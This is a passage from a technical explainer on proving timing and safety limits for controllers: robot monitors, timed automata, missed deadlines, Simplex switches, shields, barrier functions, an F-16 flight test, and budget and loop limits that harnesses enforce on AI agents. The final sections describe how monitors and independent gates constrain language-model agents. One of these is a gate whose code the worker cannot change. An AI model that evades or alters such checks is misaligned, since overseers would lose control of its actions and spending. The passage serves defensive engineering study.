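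The machine-code theorem also allows the program to exit with an error if it runs out of memory, and the guarantee that the robot is in a safe state does not cover such a run. So if the program exits while the robot is moving, the proof does not show that the motors will stop. Bohrer and colleagues suggest that a future version could avoid allocating memory while it runs.

#### The control period was only measured

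The argument assumes that every control cycle finishes within ε, which VeriPhy does not prove. Bohrer and colleagues measured control cycles of 180 to 220 ms, mostly spent communicating with the distance sensor through a driver written in Python. In their simulations they set ε to 220 ms, the top of the measured range.

The sandbox clears unused memory after every cycle to make its timing more predictable, but this doesn't put an upper limit on cycle time. To prove a limit, an engineer would need worst-case execution time (WCET) bounds for the sandbox, the untrusted controller and the sensor driver, including Python itself, as well as a bound on operating system delays. The machine-checked proof shows that the robot is safe if every cycle takes at most 220 ms, but without these bounds, the only evidence that every cycle does is a set of measurements.

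#### The robot trials

The robot was a GoPiGo3, a small two-motor machine built around a Raspberry Pi. It started 75 cm from an obstacle and drove straight towards it at speeds of 10 to 25 cm/s.

The researchers tried two main controllers. The correct one drove at a constant speed and stopped when it had to. The faulty one jumped to top speed near the obstacle. The controller monitor rejected the unsafe command, and the fallback took over about 4.6 cm from the obstacle and stopped the robot about 2.6 cm away. In the model, the robot stops instantly, but the real robot needs about 2.5 cm to stop from full speed, so the researchers built this distance into the sensor readings.

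The tests also included a moving obstacle, although the model assumes the obstacle is still. When the obstacle moved away, the robot followed and stopped close to the obstacle's final position. When it approached, the robot stopped before reaching it, but stopping can't prevent a collision if the obstacle keeps coming. In simulation, the plant monitor detected large errors in the sensor readings and an obstacle that behaved maliciously. Small sensor errors caused no alarm.

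These trials show that the monitors are fast enough for this robot and don't stop it needlessly. Like any timing tests, they don't prove a limit on the control period.

### Timed automata

The other main way to model a controller's timing is a *timed automaton*. It consists of locations, such as "waiting" and "braking", connected by edges that the system can follow. It also has clocks, which all advance at the same rate. An edge can have a *guard*, a condition on the clocks that must be true before the system can follow that edge. Following an edge can also reset some clocks to zero. A location can limit how long the system stays there.

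For the light curtain, breaking a beam would reset a clock x and move the system to "stopping". If the blade is still moving when x passes 0.20 seconds, the system enters a location called "late". To prove the time limit, a tool checks that no run can reach "late". The clocks can take infinitely many values, but Rajeev Alur and David Dill showed in the 1990s how to sort these values into finitely many groups whose members behave alike, so a computer can always determine whether "late" is reachable if it has enough time and memory. With differential dynamic logic, a person may first have to find an invariant. But the clocks of a timed automaton measure only time, so tracking the robot's distance from a wall would require a richer model.

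A *priced* timed automaton also tracks cost. Each location has a price per second, and each edge can have a fixed price. Suppose a controller can rent extra computing power, which costs 3 cents to start, 5 cents a second to run and 1 cent a second to keep on standby. If the guards allow one start and at most 4 seconds of running in every 10 seconds, the highest cost for those 10 seconds is 3 + (4 × 5) + (6 × 1) = 29 cents.

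The limit on cost here follows from limits on time. In the usual form of the model, guards can test the clocks but not the cost accumulated so far. A tool can still use the automaton to prove that a controller stays within its budget, but a controller that has to stop when its budget runs out also needs a meter to track the cost.

### Correct models that nobody can build

A timed automaton can react to an event instantly, and its clocks are perfect. It can take infinitely many actions in a finite time, such as at ½ second, ¾ second, ⅞ second and so on, without ever reaching 1 second. A tool may prove that such a controller is safe even though no computer could run it.

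Ruling out controllers that act infinitely often in a finite time doesn't solve the problem. De Wulf, Doyen and Raskin, in *Almost ASAP Semantics*, give an example of a controller that has to exchange three signals with a machine. If we take the unit of time to be a second, it works like this:

- The controller sends a start signal every second.
- The machine reports that it is ready one second after the controller's last acknowledgement, or at the start signal if that comes later.
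- The controller acknowledges the report. If the acknowledgement doesn't arrive within one second of the start signal, the machine fails.

A controller that acknowledges instantly is safe forever, because all three signals occur together at every whole second. If each acknowledgement takes 1 ms, the first is 1 ms late, which makes the machine's next report 1 ms late and the second acknowledgement 2 ms late. These delays add up until the machine fails after about 1,000 rounds, or 17 minutes, and a faster computer would only postpone the failure.

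A controller could survive by taking ½ second for the first acknowledgement, ¼ for the second, ⅛ for the third and so on, because these delays never add up to a full second. It would take only three actions per round, but it would have to become faster without limit.

If the machine instead allows two seconds, the delays stop accumulating, because the controller sends its next start signal later once it has fallen a second behind. De Wulf and colleagues found that this version is safe for any reaction delay below a third of a second.

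Small errors in the clocks can have a similar effect. *Re-verification of a Lip Synchronization Protocol using Robust Reachability* (2010) describes a result by Anuj Puri, who showed that a timed automaton can be safe with perfect clocks yet reach a forbidden location if the clocks drift apart, however slowly. Puri proposed computing which locations the system can reach when the drift is infinitely small. Calculating exactly how much drift a system tolerates is harder, and no general procedure exists for automata with three clocks.

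#### Adding delays to the proof

De Wulf and colleagues' remedy lets engineers design the controller as if it reacted instantly, then verify a version in which it may take up to Δ to detect an event and up to Δ to act, and each guard is wider by Δ at both ends. A tool then searches for the largest Δ at which the system is still safe. If only Δ = 0 works, as for the machine that allows one second, nobody can build the controller.

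If the system is safe with some delay Δ, it is also safe with any shorter delay, because the proof covers every delay from zero up to Δ. This isn't true of every timing problem. The processors with timing anomalies are an exception.

A simple program can then implement the controller. It reads its clock, checks for new events, takes an action if a guard allows one, and repeats. Suppose each pass takes at most L and the clock ticks every P. De Wulf and colleagues proved that the program keeps the controller's safety guarantee if

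3L + 4P < Δ

If the clock can also drift by a fraction r, and M is the longest time that appears in the controller's guards, the condition becomes

(2rM + (3 + r)L + (4 + 2r)P)/(1 − r) < Δ

They applied this to the Lego Mindstorms, a programmable toy brick. It can complete a pass in 6 ms, its clock ticks every millisecond, and they assumed the clock drifts by at most 1 per cent. With M = 2 seconds, the left-hand side is about 63 ms, well below the 333 ms that the two-second machine allows. Most of the 63 ms is due to drift, without which the total would be 22 ms. With the same clock, each pass could take up to about 95 ms and still meet the 333 ms limit.

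An engineer still has to show that no pass takes longer than L, which is again a WCET problem. The theorem shows how large L can be.

In *Systematic Implementation of Real-Time Models*, De Wulf, Doyen and Raskin describe tools that check a controller in this way and generate code from it. Later methods search for robust controllers automatically. *Controller Synthesis in Timed Büchi Automata* (2024) treats this search as a game in which an opponent disturbs the timing of the controller's moves, and considers systems where some steps must happen at an exact time.

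### When a controller can miss a deadline

A single late decision can cause a collision if the robot is driving at full speed 5.5 cm from an obstacle. Many other controllers can miss a deadline now and then because a slightly old command is still nearly right, and engineers often rely on this. *Control-System Stability Under Consecutive Deadline Misses Constraints* (Maggio, Hamann and colleagues, 2020) explains that industrial systems often aim to use more than 80 per cent of the processor to save money. Their designers work from average running times plus a safety margin, so a burst of extra work can make the controller late several times in a row.

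A *weakly-hard* limit allows some missed deadlines but sets a maximum, such as two in any ten periods or three in a row. The control engineer then has to prove that the system can tolerate that many misses.

Suppose the error in some quantity, such as a motor's current, halves each time the controller meets its deadline and grows by 20 per cent each time it misses. If the controller repeatedly misses three deadlines and then meets one, each cycle multiplies the error by 1.2<sup>3</sup> × 0.5 ≈ 0.86, so the error shrinks over time. With four misses per cycle, the factor is about 1.04, and the error grows without limit. The system is therefore stable as long as the controller never misses more than three deadlines in a row.

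Real systems have several quantities that affect one another, so matrices take the place of the factors 1.2 and 0.5. Let A<sub>H</sub> be the matrix for a period in which the controller meets its deadline and A<sub>M</sub> the matrix for a miss. If at most n misses can occur in a row, every run is a sequence of blocks of the form

A<sub>H</sub>A<sub>M</sub><sup>i</sup>, with i from 0 to n

Each block represents i misses followed by a success. Some ways of handling a miss need more matrices, for example because the controller finishes late and uses an old sensor reading.

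The *joint spectral radius* of these blocks is the fastest average rate at which any sequence of them can make the state grow. The system is stable if and only if this rate is below 1. Testing only the longest run of misses isn't enough, because Maggio and colleagues found systems that were stable when n misses and a success repeated forever but unstable when the number of misses varied between 0 and n. No algorithm can always decide whether the joint spectral radius is below 1, but existing tools usually give close upper and lower bounds.

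#### An electric steering motor

Maggio and colleagues applied the method to a car's electric steering motor, whose controller runs every 10 microseconds. They considered two commands the system could apply after a miss, zero or the previous command, and three ways to treat the unfinished computation. The system can kill it, let it finish and skip the next one, or let it finish while the next one waits in a queue. The table gives the largest number of consecutive misses for which they proved the motor stable.

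| Unfinished computation | Command set to zero | Previous command held |
|---|---|---|
| Kill it | any number | 2 |
| Finish it and skip the next | 17 | 1 |
| Finish it and queue the next | 1 | 0 |

The same controller and motor tolerate different numbers of consecutive missed deadlines depending on how a miss is handled. If the command is set to zero and the next computation is skipped, the motor is stable with up to 17 consecutive misses, but some sequence with up to 18 makes it unstable. If the previous command is held and the next computation is queued, even misses that are never consecutive can make it unstable.

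This motor settles down without any control, so applying no command is often safer than applying an old one. The researchers also studied an unstable system, similar to a Segway. With the unfinished computation killed, they proved that system stable for five consecutive missed deadlines if it held the previous command, but for only one if it set the command to zero. An engineer therefore can't assume that the result for one plant holds for another.

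Killing the computation gives the highest number in both examples, but it is hard to do safely. The controller may have updated only some of its internal data, and the system has to undo those changes. If the controller was late because of its input, the next attempt will start from similar input and may be late too.

#### Later work on missed deadlines

*Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021) extends the method from consecutive misses to more general patterns, such as a maximum number of misses in a given number of periods. Constraints of this kind can allow more misses in a row. In the example above, four consecutive misses are harmless if enough successes always follow.

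Researchers have also begun to use the tolerated misses for other purposes. *REPOSE* (2026) runs a security check when a task behaves abnormally, even if the check may make the task miss its deadline. It uses a weakly-hard limit and the system's physical safety to decide whether it can run the check at that moment.

#### Stability and safety

A stable system can still cause harm, because stability means only that errors eventually die away. In the simple example, three consecutive misses increase the error by 73 per cent before the next success reduces it. If the machine breaks when the error grows by half, those three misses would break it even though the system is provably stable. Maggio and colleagues also warn that a controller that tolerates misses may perform badly while they occur.

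To be safe, the robot must never reach the obstacle, so its margin must cover the farthest it can travel between decisions. If it keeps its previous speed while the controller misses n deadlines in a row, and the next decision uses a fresh sensor reading, that distance is (n + 1) × 5.5 cm. Tolerating one miss therefore doubles the margin to 11 cm. If the motor electronics instead set the speed to zero at each missed deadline, 5.5 cm is still enough. They must also discard the late command when it arrives, because the controller computed it from a distance measured before the robot moved closer to the obstacle.

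## Can a verified limit make an unverified controller safe?

The robot in the VeriPhy tests is easy to protect because it can stop almost at once. A car or an aircraft needs much more room to recover, so by the time a command looks dangerous, it may be too late to replace it. Engineers therefore have to work out in advance how long an untrusted controller can operate the vehicle.

The usual design is the *Simplex architecture*. It has an untrusted main controller, a simpler verified fallback, and a switch that gives the fallback control while it can still recover the system. Researchers developed it in the 1990s, and Lui Sha set out the general principle in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". According to Crenshaw (2008), the combined system keeps the safety of the fallback and gains the features of the main controller.

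Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but can't verify a faster one. They give the fast program a time limit and let it rearrange the list only through a verified routine that can't add, delete or change items. If the fast program finishes in time, a simple check shows whether the list is in order. If the fast program is late or leaves the list out of order, the slow program sorts it. The result is always correct, and the total time is at most the time limit plus the time for the check and the slow program.

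There may be no way to check that a controller's command is correct, because nobody can say what the correct command is. Simplex checks only whether the fallback controller could still recover after the command is carried out. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a normal controller with complex software and a second controller based on the 747's well-understood control laws. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the second one can handle.

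According to Sha, engineers have to verify that faults in the main controller can't corrupt the fallback or the switch, that the verified parts run on time, and that the fallback works despite every fault the design allows for. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the main controller. If both controllers depend on one operating system and it crashes, neither can act. For this reason, Sha's group planned to build the fallback into a separate programmable chip.

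### How long the switch can wait

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *admissible* if it breaks no limit and *recoverable* if the fallback can keep the system within its limits from then on. The switch must act while the state is still recoverable, leaving a margin for what can happen before its next decision.

We can calculate this margin for a vehicle approaching a stationary obstacle at speed v. Its main controller can accelerate by at most A, and the fallback brakes at b. Let ε be the longest time from one decision until the brakes could take hold after the next. In the worst case, the vehicle accelerates for all of that time. It then

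- travels εv + Aε²/2 before it starts to brake
- reaches a speed of v + Aε
- needs another (v + Aε)²/2b to stop.

Adding the two distances and rearranging gives the switching distance:

v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

The first term is the braking distance from the current speed. The second is the extra distance needed to wait for one more decision. At 20 m/s, with A = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and ε = 0.3 s, the braking distance is 40 m and the switching distance is about 48.5 m. With ε = 0.8 s, the switching distance increases to about 63.3 m.

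Now suppose the designer assumes a delay of 0.3 s, but the actual delay is 0.8 s. At 48.5 m from the obstacle, the switch may let the main controller continue. The vehicle then covers 16.6 m and reaches 21.6 m/s before it brakes. It hits the obstacle at about 12 m/s, even if everything in the software except the timing worked as designed.

The formula holds for any main controller that can't exceed A. For systems with more quantities to track, engineers often describe the recoverable states with an ellipsoid, which they can check with a single formula.

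A switch that returns control as soon as the vehicle is safe may flip back and forth at the boundary. Hobbs and colleagues describe *latched* designs, which avoid this by keeping the fallback active until the system meets a separate release condition.

### Shields for controllers that learn

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, rewarding actions that lead to good results. Without protection, the controller may have to crash many times before it learns not to. A *shield* checks each action and replaces unsafe ones, during and after training.

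For a simple model, a computer can work out the shield in advance. Suppose a vehicle on a row of cells moves 0, 1 or 2 cells per step and can change its speed by at most 1 between steps. If it has just moved 2 cells and is now touching a wall, it will crash, because its next step must take it at least 1 cell forward. The computer marks this state as unsafe, then marks any state in which every action could lead to an unsafe one, and repeats until it finds no more. The shield blocks actions that could lead to a marked state, such as accelerating from speed 1 when the vehicle is two cells from the wall.

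Real positions and speeds are continuous. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note that dividing them into cells can reduce precision and safety, and that methods that do this scale poorly with the number of quantities. They instead derive the shield from a proof in differential dynamic logic, the language of the VeriPhy proof. Their basic rule for a train that must stop before a given point is the switching distance above.

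A fixed shield has to allow for the worst case of anything the designer doesn't know. Suppose a train's brakes can slow it at 5 m/s², but a downhill slope could reduce that by up to 2 m/s². From 20 m/s, the shield must allow 67 m for braking. If measurements show that the slope reduces braking by at most 0.5 m/s², 45 m is enough.

Feng and colleagues' *adaptive* shields tighten such limits during the run. The designer proves in advance that the shield is safe for any values of the unknown quantities within given bounds. During the run, statistical inference narrows the bounds. The software deducts each estimate's small chance of being wrong from a fixed safety budget. If the real system fits the model, the chance that a run ever becomes unsafe is at most the budget.

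The controller can help decide when to make an estimate and how to weight the measurements, but it can't read their values first. Otherwise it could keep only the measurements that made a risky action look safe. For the same reason, the software never reuses a measurement in a later control cycle.

They tested the shields in simulation. The table gives average scores after training (higher is better) and the number of crashes during training without a shield.

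| Task | Crashes, no shield | Score, no shield | Score, adaptive shield | Score, fixed shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 111 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Train on irregular tracks | 103 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Train on smoother tracks | 94 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 326 | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 987 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

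No controller crashed in training or testing with either kind of shield, whereas without a shield, controllers still crashed after training in four of the five settings. The adaptive shield restored much of the performance lost with the fixed one, and shielding increased training time by at most 15 per cent. But the simulations satisfied the assumptions of the proofs, so the absence of crashes doesn't show that those assumptions would hold for a real train.

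The allowed probability of failure also accumulates over repeated runs. Most of the tests allowed one in ten million per run, so over a million runs the guarantee is only that the chance of any failure is at most 10 per cent.

### Control barrier functions

A switch that takes over completely can be abrupt, and a *control barrier function* offers a way to intervene gradually. It is a number h, calculated from the state, that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. To keep the system inside, it is enough, under some technical conditions, that h never falls while it is at zero. The barrier condition asks for more:

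dh/dt ≥ −αh

The designer chooses the positive constant α. The condition allows h to fall quickly far from the edge, but more and more slowly as h approaches zero. If the condition always holds, h is never less than h(0)e<sup>−αt</sup>, so it never reaches zero. At each moment, the filter picks the command that is closest to the requested one among those that satisfy the condition.

For the VeriPhy robot, we can take h to be the distance d to the obstacle. Since d falls at the rate v, the condition becomes v ≤ αd. If α is 5 per second, a robot 4 cm from the obstacle may drive at 20 cm/s, provided it slows continuously as it gets closer.

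A computer checks the condition only at sampling instants and holds the same command in between. With a control period of 0.22 s, the robot would travel 4.4 cm at 20 cm/s and hit the obstacle, even though its command passed the check. To prevent this, the condition needs a margin for how much its two sides can change during one period. In this example, the limit on speed becomes

v ≤ αd/(1 + αε)

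At 4 cm, the robot may then drive at up to 9.5 cm/s. At that speed it covers 2.1 cm before the next check, and the original condition holds throughout. The continuous proof now depends on ε as well.

h must also account for the strength of the actuators. A good choice for a car is h = d − v²/2b, the distance left over after full braking. Full braking keeps this number constant, so the car always has at least one command that satisfies the condition. Distance alone would not work, because the brakes may be too weak to slow the car as fast as the condition requires.

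### Predictive safety filters

A formula for the recoverable region can be hard to find for complicated systems, so a *predictive safety filter* checks one state at a time instead. Before it accepts a command, it simulates one control period under that command, followed by a backup plan. The simulated run must stay within the limits and end in a small region of states that the designer has already proved safe, such as a car at rest or an aircraft flying a holding circle.

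If the run passes, the filter accepts the command and stores the backup plan. If the next command fails, the system follows the stored plan, which is still valid as long as the system has moved as predicted. A simulation of a few seconds can therefore support a guarantee that holds indefinitely. The car in our example needs about 4.4 seconds of simulation, with 0.3 for the wait and 4.1 for braking to a stop.

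Simulations usually calculate the state at separate moments. A car travelling at 20 m/s moves 2 m between checks made every 0.1 s, so the filter could miss a barrier less than 2 m thick. Hobbs and colleagues suggest using smaller steps or adding a safety margin that covers the gaps. They also warn that predictions can become less accurate further into the future.

The simulation also takes time. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes versions that use a stored safe plan if the check doesn't finish in time. It contrasts them with conditions that engineers calculate in advance, which need very little computing during the run but can be stricter than necessary.

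All of these methods need to know the current state to within a known error and the longest possible delay. They differ in what else they require:

| Method | What it must know about the plant |
|---|---|
| Simplex | The states from which the fallback can recover, and how far the plant can move before the next decision |
| Shield | Every result an action could have, or proved limits on quantities such as acceleration and braking |
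| Control barrier function | The equations of motion, the strength of the actuators, and how much the barrier condition can change between samples |
| Predictive safety filter | A model accurate enough to simulate the whole backup plan, and a final region known to be safe |

### Limits that hold only on average

Some learning methods define safety as a limit on average cost and look for the controller with the highest reward that stays within it. This is much weaker than a hard limit on each run. If 99 runs cost $5 each and one costs $505, the average is $10, so a $10 limit on the average holds even though one run went $495 over.

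When costs can't be negative, an average of at most $10 per run guarantees only that no more than one run in ten costs $100 or more. If the cost is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, a limit of 0.001 on the average allows one crash in every thousand runs. The average may also exceed its limit if the controller meets different conditions from those in training. Feng and colleagues note that several methods of learning under safety constraints don't guarantee that the constraints hold during training or in use.

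An average limit still suits something like energy use, where the total matters and one high-energy run does little harm. Engineers can also combine the two approaches by training a controller to keep its average cost low and using a filter to enforce the hard limits.

### A flight test on an F-16

In September 2024, researchers and the US Air Force Test Pilot School tested a filter called Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a human pilot flew the aircraft and tried to break the limits.

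Guardrails repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees. It calculates the smallest safety margin h that the aircraft would have on the way and uses it to blend the pilot's command with the backup:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, where λ = e<sup>−βh</sup>

The constant β determines how early the filter starts shifting control from the pilot to the backup. λ is close to zero well inside the limits, where the pilot has almost full control, and reaches 1 at the edge, where the backup has full control. Blending the two in this way avoids the optimisation that barrier filters normally have to perform at every step.

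The researchers ran 14 tests over five flights. The limits included an altitude floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, a boundary the aircraft must not cross, and a load between 0.2 and 4 g. They describe all 14 tests as successful. The aircraft stayed within the altitude limits and never crossed the boundary, but the measured load exceeded its limits by fractions of a g.

The cause was a simplification in the model, which assumed that the aircraft's load follows the command without overshooting. The researchers had therefore limited load by capping the command, but the real aircraft does overshoot. They suggest a lower cap or a better model of the actuators. The model also treated the aircraft as a single point and ignored wind.

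When the pilot kept pushing towards the floor, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down as control passed back and forth between the pilot and the filter. A stronger override would have reduced this but left the pilot with less control. The filter also began to act quite far above the floor. The 14 tests show that such a filter can work on a full-size jet, but they provide little evidence about rare failures.

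### Guardrails for language-model agents

Most guardrails for language models classify outputs as safe or unsafe and block the unsafe ones. In *From Refusal to Recovery* (2026), Pandya, Bland and colleagues argue that an agent also needs a way to recover, because refusing to answer doesn't, for example, stop a car that the agent is steering towards an obstacle.

Their system, ReGuard, uses the same idea as a predictive filter but learns it from experience. The designer defines a margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a budget. The safety value of a situation is the best worst-case margin that any sequence of actions could achieve:

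V = max over policies (min over time of the margin)

If V is negative, failure is unavoidable. The researchers trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to estimate V from text descriptions and to choose recovery actions. When the estimate for a proposed action is zero or less, ReGuard substitutes its own action.

In a driving simulation, they let each model choose every action with the aim of staying safe:

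| Model | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that sees the true positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard did far better than much larger models that had no special training for the task, although those models date from 2024 and 2025. Its failure rate was still 18.8 per cent, which is nowhere near a guarantee. It also overestimated its ability to recover, flagging only 56 per cent of the actions from which its recovery would fail.

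Another experiment shows why the switch and the fallback have to match. The researchers paired a recovery policy that worked well by itself with a monitor that looked only one step ahead. Success hardly improved, because the monitor raised the alarm too late for the policy to steer away. The monitor by itself had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation whenever it detected danger.

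In a shopping test, the agent had to bring a cart below $50 before checkout. One cart held seven items worth $469.89, and the agent could remove only five. An unprotected Llama model removed the wrong ones and finished at $118.98, while ReGuard finished at $40.94. Over eight starting carts, ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded seven times. Ordinary code could have enforced the $50 limit with certainty by rejecting any larger payment, but ReGuard helped the agent reach a cart it could buy.

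### When no safe fallback exists

Stopping is a good fallback for a small robot but not for an aircraft in flight. Hobbs and colleagues suggest other fallbacks, such as a holding circle for an aircraft or a safe orbit for a spacecraft. The designer has to find a fallback before the system starts and then keep the system within reach of it. If none exists, the methods above can't guarantee safety indefinitely.

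An unexpected event can also put a system outside the recoverable region. *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*, by Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues, describes a safety controller for this case. It works with ACAS X, a US system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid other aircraft. The controller ensures that the pilot receives provably safe advice if any exists. Otherwise, it chooses the advice with the largest guaranteed vertical separation, which may still be too little to prevent a collision.

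### When the sensors are wrong

As with the water tank, the designer can allow for sensor errors with a known limit, but not for an obstacle that the sensor misses. If the vehicle in our example may be up to 3 m closer to the obstacle and travelling up to 1 m/s faster than its sensor indicates, the switching distance rises from 48.5 m to about 56 m.

Kouskoulas and colleagues tested their safety controller in simulated encounters where the 2016 version of ACAS X could give advice that led to a collision. When sensor errors stayed within the range the proof assumed, the controller prevented every near mid-air collision. They then set the controller to expect perfect readings and added realistic noise. In this test, near mid-air collisions occurred in about 45 per cent of encounters with the safety controller, compared with about 90 per cent with ACAS X alone.

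The controller was still useful, but the proof no longer applied. In a broader sample of 500,000 encounters, again with noise, it reduced the risk by only 3.6 per cent, because the situations it was designed for were rare. Wrong sensor readings can even make the override dangerous, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

### When several filters conflict

Two filters that are each safe alone can fail when combined. Suppose an aircraft is diving at 45 degrees and 200 m/s. One filter protects an altitude floor. It assumes the aircraft can pull up at 6 g, so it doesn't start the pull-up until about 230 m above the floor. A second filter caps the load at 4 g. Pulling up at 4 g takes about 380 m of altitude, so the aircraft drops roughly 150 m below the floor.

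The remedy is to calculate the recoverable region with all the limits in force. Guardrails does this for altitude and position by taking the smallest of the safety margins and using one backup turn that respects every limit. For systems with many parts, *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) gives each component a contract stating what the component guarantees and what it assumes about the others. A proof then has to show that the components' guarantees satisfy each other's assumptions.

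Sometimes no command can satisfy every limit. The designer has to decide in advance which limit matters most in such cases, and the guarantee for the others then no longer holds.

### When the recoverable region is too small

A filter can keep a system safe but make it much less useful. If the designer has to allow for an icy road on which the vehicle brakes at only 2 m/s², the switching distance at 20 m/s grows from 48.5 m to about 112 m. With only 48.5 m of clear road ahead, the vehicle could then drive at no more than about 12.8 m/s, even on dry days.

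Measuring the road surface would help, and adaptive shields are based on this idea. A better fallback can also recover from more states. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) describes extensions of Simplex that give the main controller much more freedom by using *reachability analysis*, which calculates all the states a system could reach.

But more precise calculations usually take longer, and the delay counts towards ε. If a better check adds 0.2 s to the 0.3 s in our example, the switching distance grows by nearly 6 m. The check is worthwhile only if it enlarges the recoverable region by more than that.

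## How are limits on an AI agent's spending and running time proved?

An AI agent's language model only produces text. When that text contains a request for a web search, a payment or another model call, ordinary software called the *harness* carries it out. The harness can therefore block any request that would exceed a limit.

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a team that deployed four research agents in late 2025 without limits on spending or running time. Two of the agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, and the team found out from a $47,000 bill. In the paper's comparison of eight widely used agent frameworks, all eight could limit the number of rounds and the running time, but none had a built-in monetary budget or a rule for sharing a budget among agents.

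### Before, during and after a call

A harness can block a call before it starts, stop it while it runs, or add up the cost afterwards. Stopping a model call at the right moment is difficult because, as Ye and Tan point out, the call's token count is usually available to the harness only after the call has finished.

A harness that checks the total only between calls can exceed the limit by up to the cost of all the calls in progress. Suppose ten agents share a budget of $100 and no call costs more than $4. If all ten check the total when it is $99.99 and then start a call, it can reach $139.99. One of Ye and Tan's agents had a limit of 40,000 tokens and had used 56,000 by the time the harness stopped it.

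To keep the total within $100, the harness has to reserve the most a call could cost before the call starts, and release whatever the call didn't use. Let s be the money already spent, q the money reserved for calls in progress, and m the most the new call can cost. The harness allows the call only if

s + q + m ≤ B

where B is the budget. If the ten agents have spent $90 between them, the harness lets two of them start a call, which brings the possible total to $98, and makes the others wait. It has to check and reserve in a single step, or two agents could both claim the same $4.

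For a model call, the harness can count the tokens it sends and set a maximum for the tokens it gets back. Multiplying each number by its price per token and adding the results gives m, an upper bound on the call's cost. This bound holds only if the provider applies the maximum to every output token it charges for, including those the model uses to reason before it answers. The metering theorem then covers the call even though its exact cost isn't known in advance.

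Running time is easier to limit than spending during a call, because the harness has a clock and can end any process it started. But the provider may still finish the request and charge for it.

### Loops with an independent gate

A limit on each call doesn't limit how many calls a task takes. In many systems an agent keeps working until it reports that it has finished, and the harness accepts the report.

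Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, replace the agent's report with a separate check. Their *bounded loop* has three parts:

- a *worker*, the AI agent that attempts the task
- a *gate*, a program that checks the result
- a *budget*, which includes a maximum number of attempts.

The harness runs the worker, then the gate, and repeats until the gate accepts the result or the attempts run out. The worker can't change the gate's code, and the gate never reads the worker's account of its work. If the gate can't run because its files are missing, the loop stops with an error, since further attempts by the worker would be wasted.

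A loop with a budget of m attempts makes at most m, because its counter rises by one with each attempt and never falls. The loop also stops early if w attempts in a row change nothing. If attempt j is the last to change anything, the loop ends after at most min(m, w + j) attempts. For example, with m = 10 and w = 3, a loop whose worker changes nothing after the second attempt stops after five. In tests of both rules with a scripted worker, the number of attempts matched the prediction in all 13 cases.

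#### When a later failure sends work back

A larger task can consist of several loops, called nodes, each of which starts only after the nodes it depends on have finished. Suppose there are five nodes, each allowed up to four attempts. If finished nodes stay finished, the whole task takes at most 20 attempts.

But a node can fail because of a mistake in an earlier one. For example, a program may keep failing its tests because its design was wrong. A *repair* reruns the earlier node and every node that depends on it, with a full set of attempts. This resets the counter that the proof relies on, so the task could alternate between design and testing forever.

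Limiting the number of repairs doesn't help if a repair resets that limit too. Suppose the testing node may order three repairs, and running a node again restores its whole budget. Testing depends on the design, so it runs again after every repair and can order three more. The task can therefore run forever without any counter exceeding its limit.

Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore give the whole run a single repair budget, R, which nothing restores. Their proof tracks the repairs left and the attempts left, which start at (3, 20) in our example with R = 3. Each attempt lowers the second number. A repair can raise the second number but always lowers the first, so (3, 0) might become (2, 20). The first number can fall only three times, and the second can fall at most 20 times between repairs, so the run must end.

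The run consists of one original pass and at most R repeats. If node v has m<sub>v</sub> attempts, then

total attempts ≤ (R + 1) × Σ m<sub>v</sub>

For the five nodes, a repair budget of 3 raises the limit from 20 attempts to 4 × 20 = 80. An operator can calculate this from the configuration before the run starts. If each attempt costs at most $2, the run costs at most $160.

Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that separate repair counters for each node would let a run continue forever, but this is true only if running a node again restores its counter. If nothing restored the counters, the run would still have to end, and the sum of the counters would replace R.

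The limit of 80 is often higher than necessary. If the five nodes form a chain and the last one can send work back only to the fourth, each repair reruns only those two nodes. The total is then at most 20 + (3 × 8) = 44.

The count of repairs also has to survive a crash, so the harness reads it from a permanent log. With this protection removed, the test of it never finished.

The theorem assumes that every run of a worker or gate ends, and it excludes time spent waiting for a person's approval. It also doesn't guarantee that any work gets done. One loop used up all its attempts because a missing setting had prevented the agent from doing anything.

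#### A limit on elapsed time

The harness has to enforce the time limit during each attempt. Let W be the declared time limit and r a reserve of less than half of W. The harness starts no attempt after W − r and cuts off any attempt still running at that point. The worker can then use the reserve for one short final turn to record what it has done, so that the next run doesn't have to start over.

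The worker's total time is therefore at most (W − r) + r = W. If the harness instead added the final turn after W, the real limit would be W plus the time the worker took to write its notes.

The harness doesn't cut off the gate, because an unfinished check gives no verdict. If the gate can take up to G, the whole run lasts at most W + G. The released software sets G equal to W, so a run can take almost twice its declared limit. With a ten-minute limit and a one-minute reserve, the worker may stop after nine minutes and the gate may take another ten, for a total of 19 minutes.

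This proof treats cutting off an attempt as instantaneous. On a real computer, the time needed to stop the process would come on top.

#### What the researchers found in their own system

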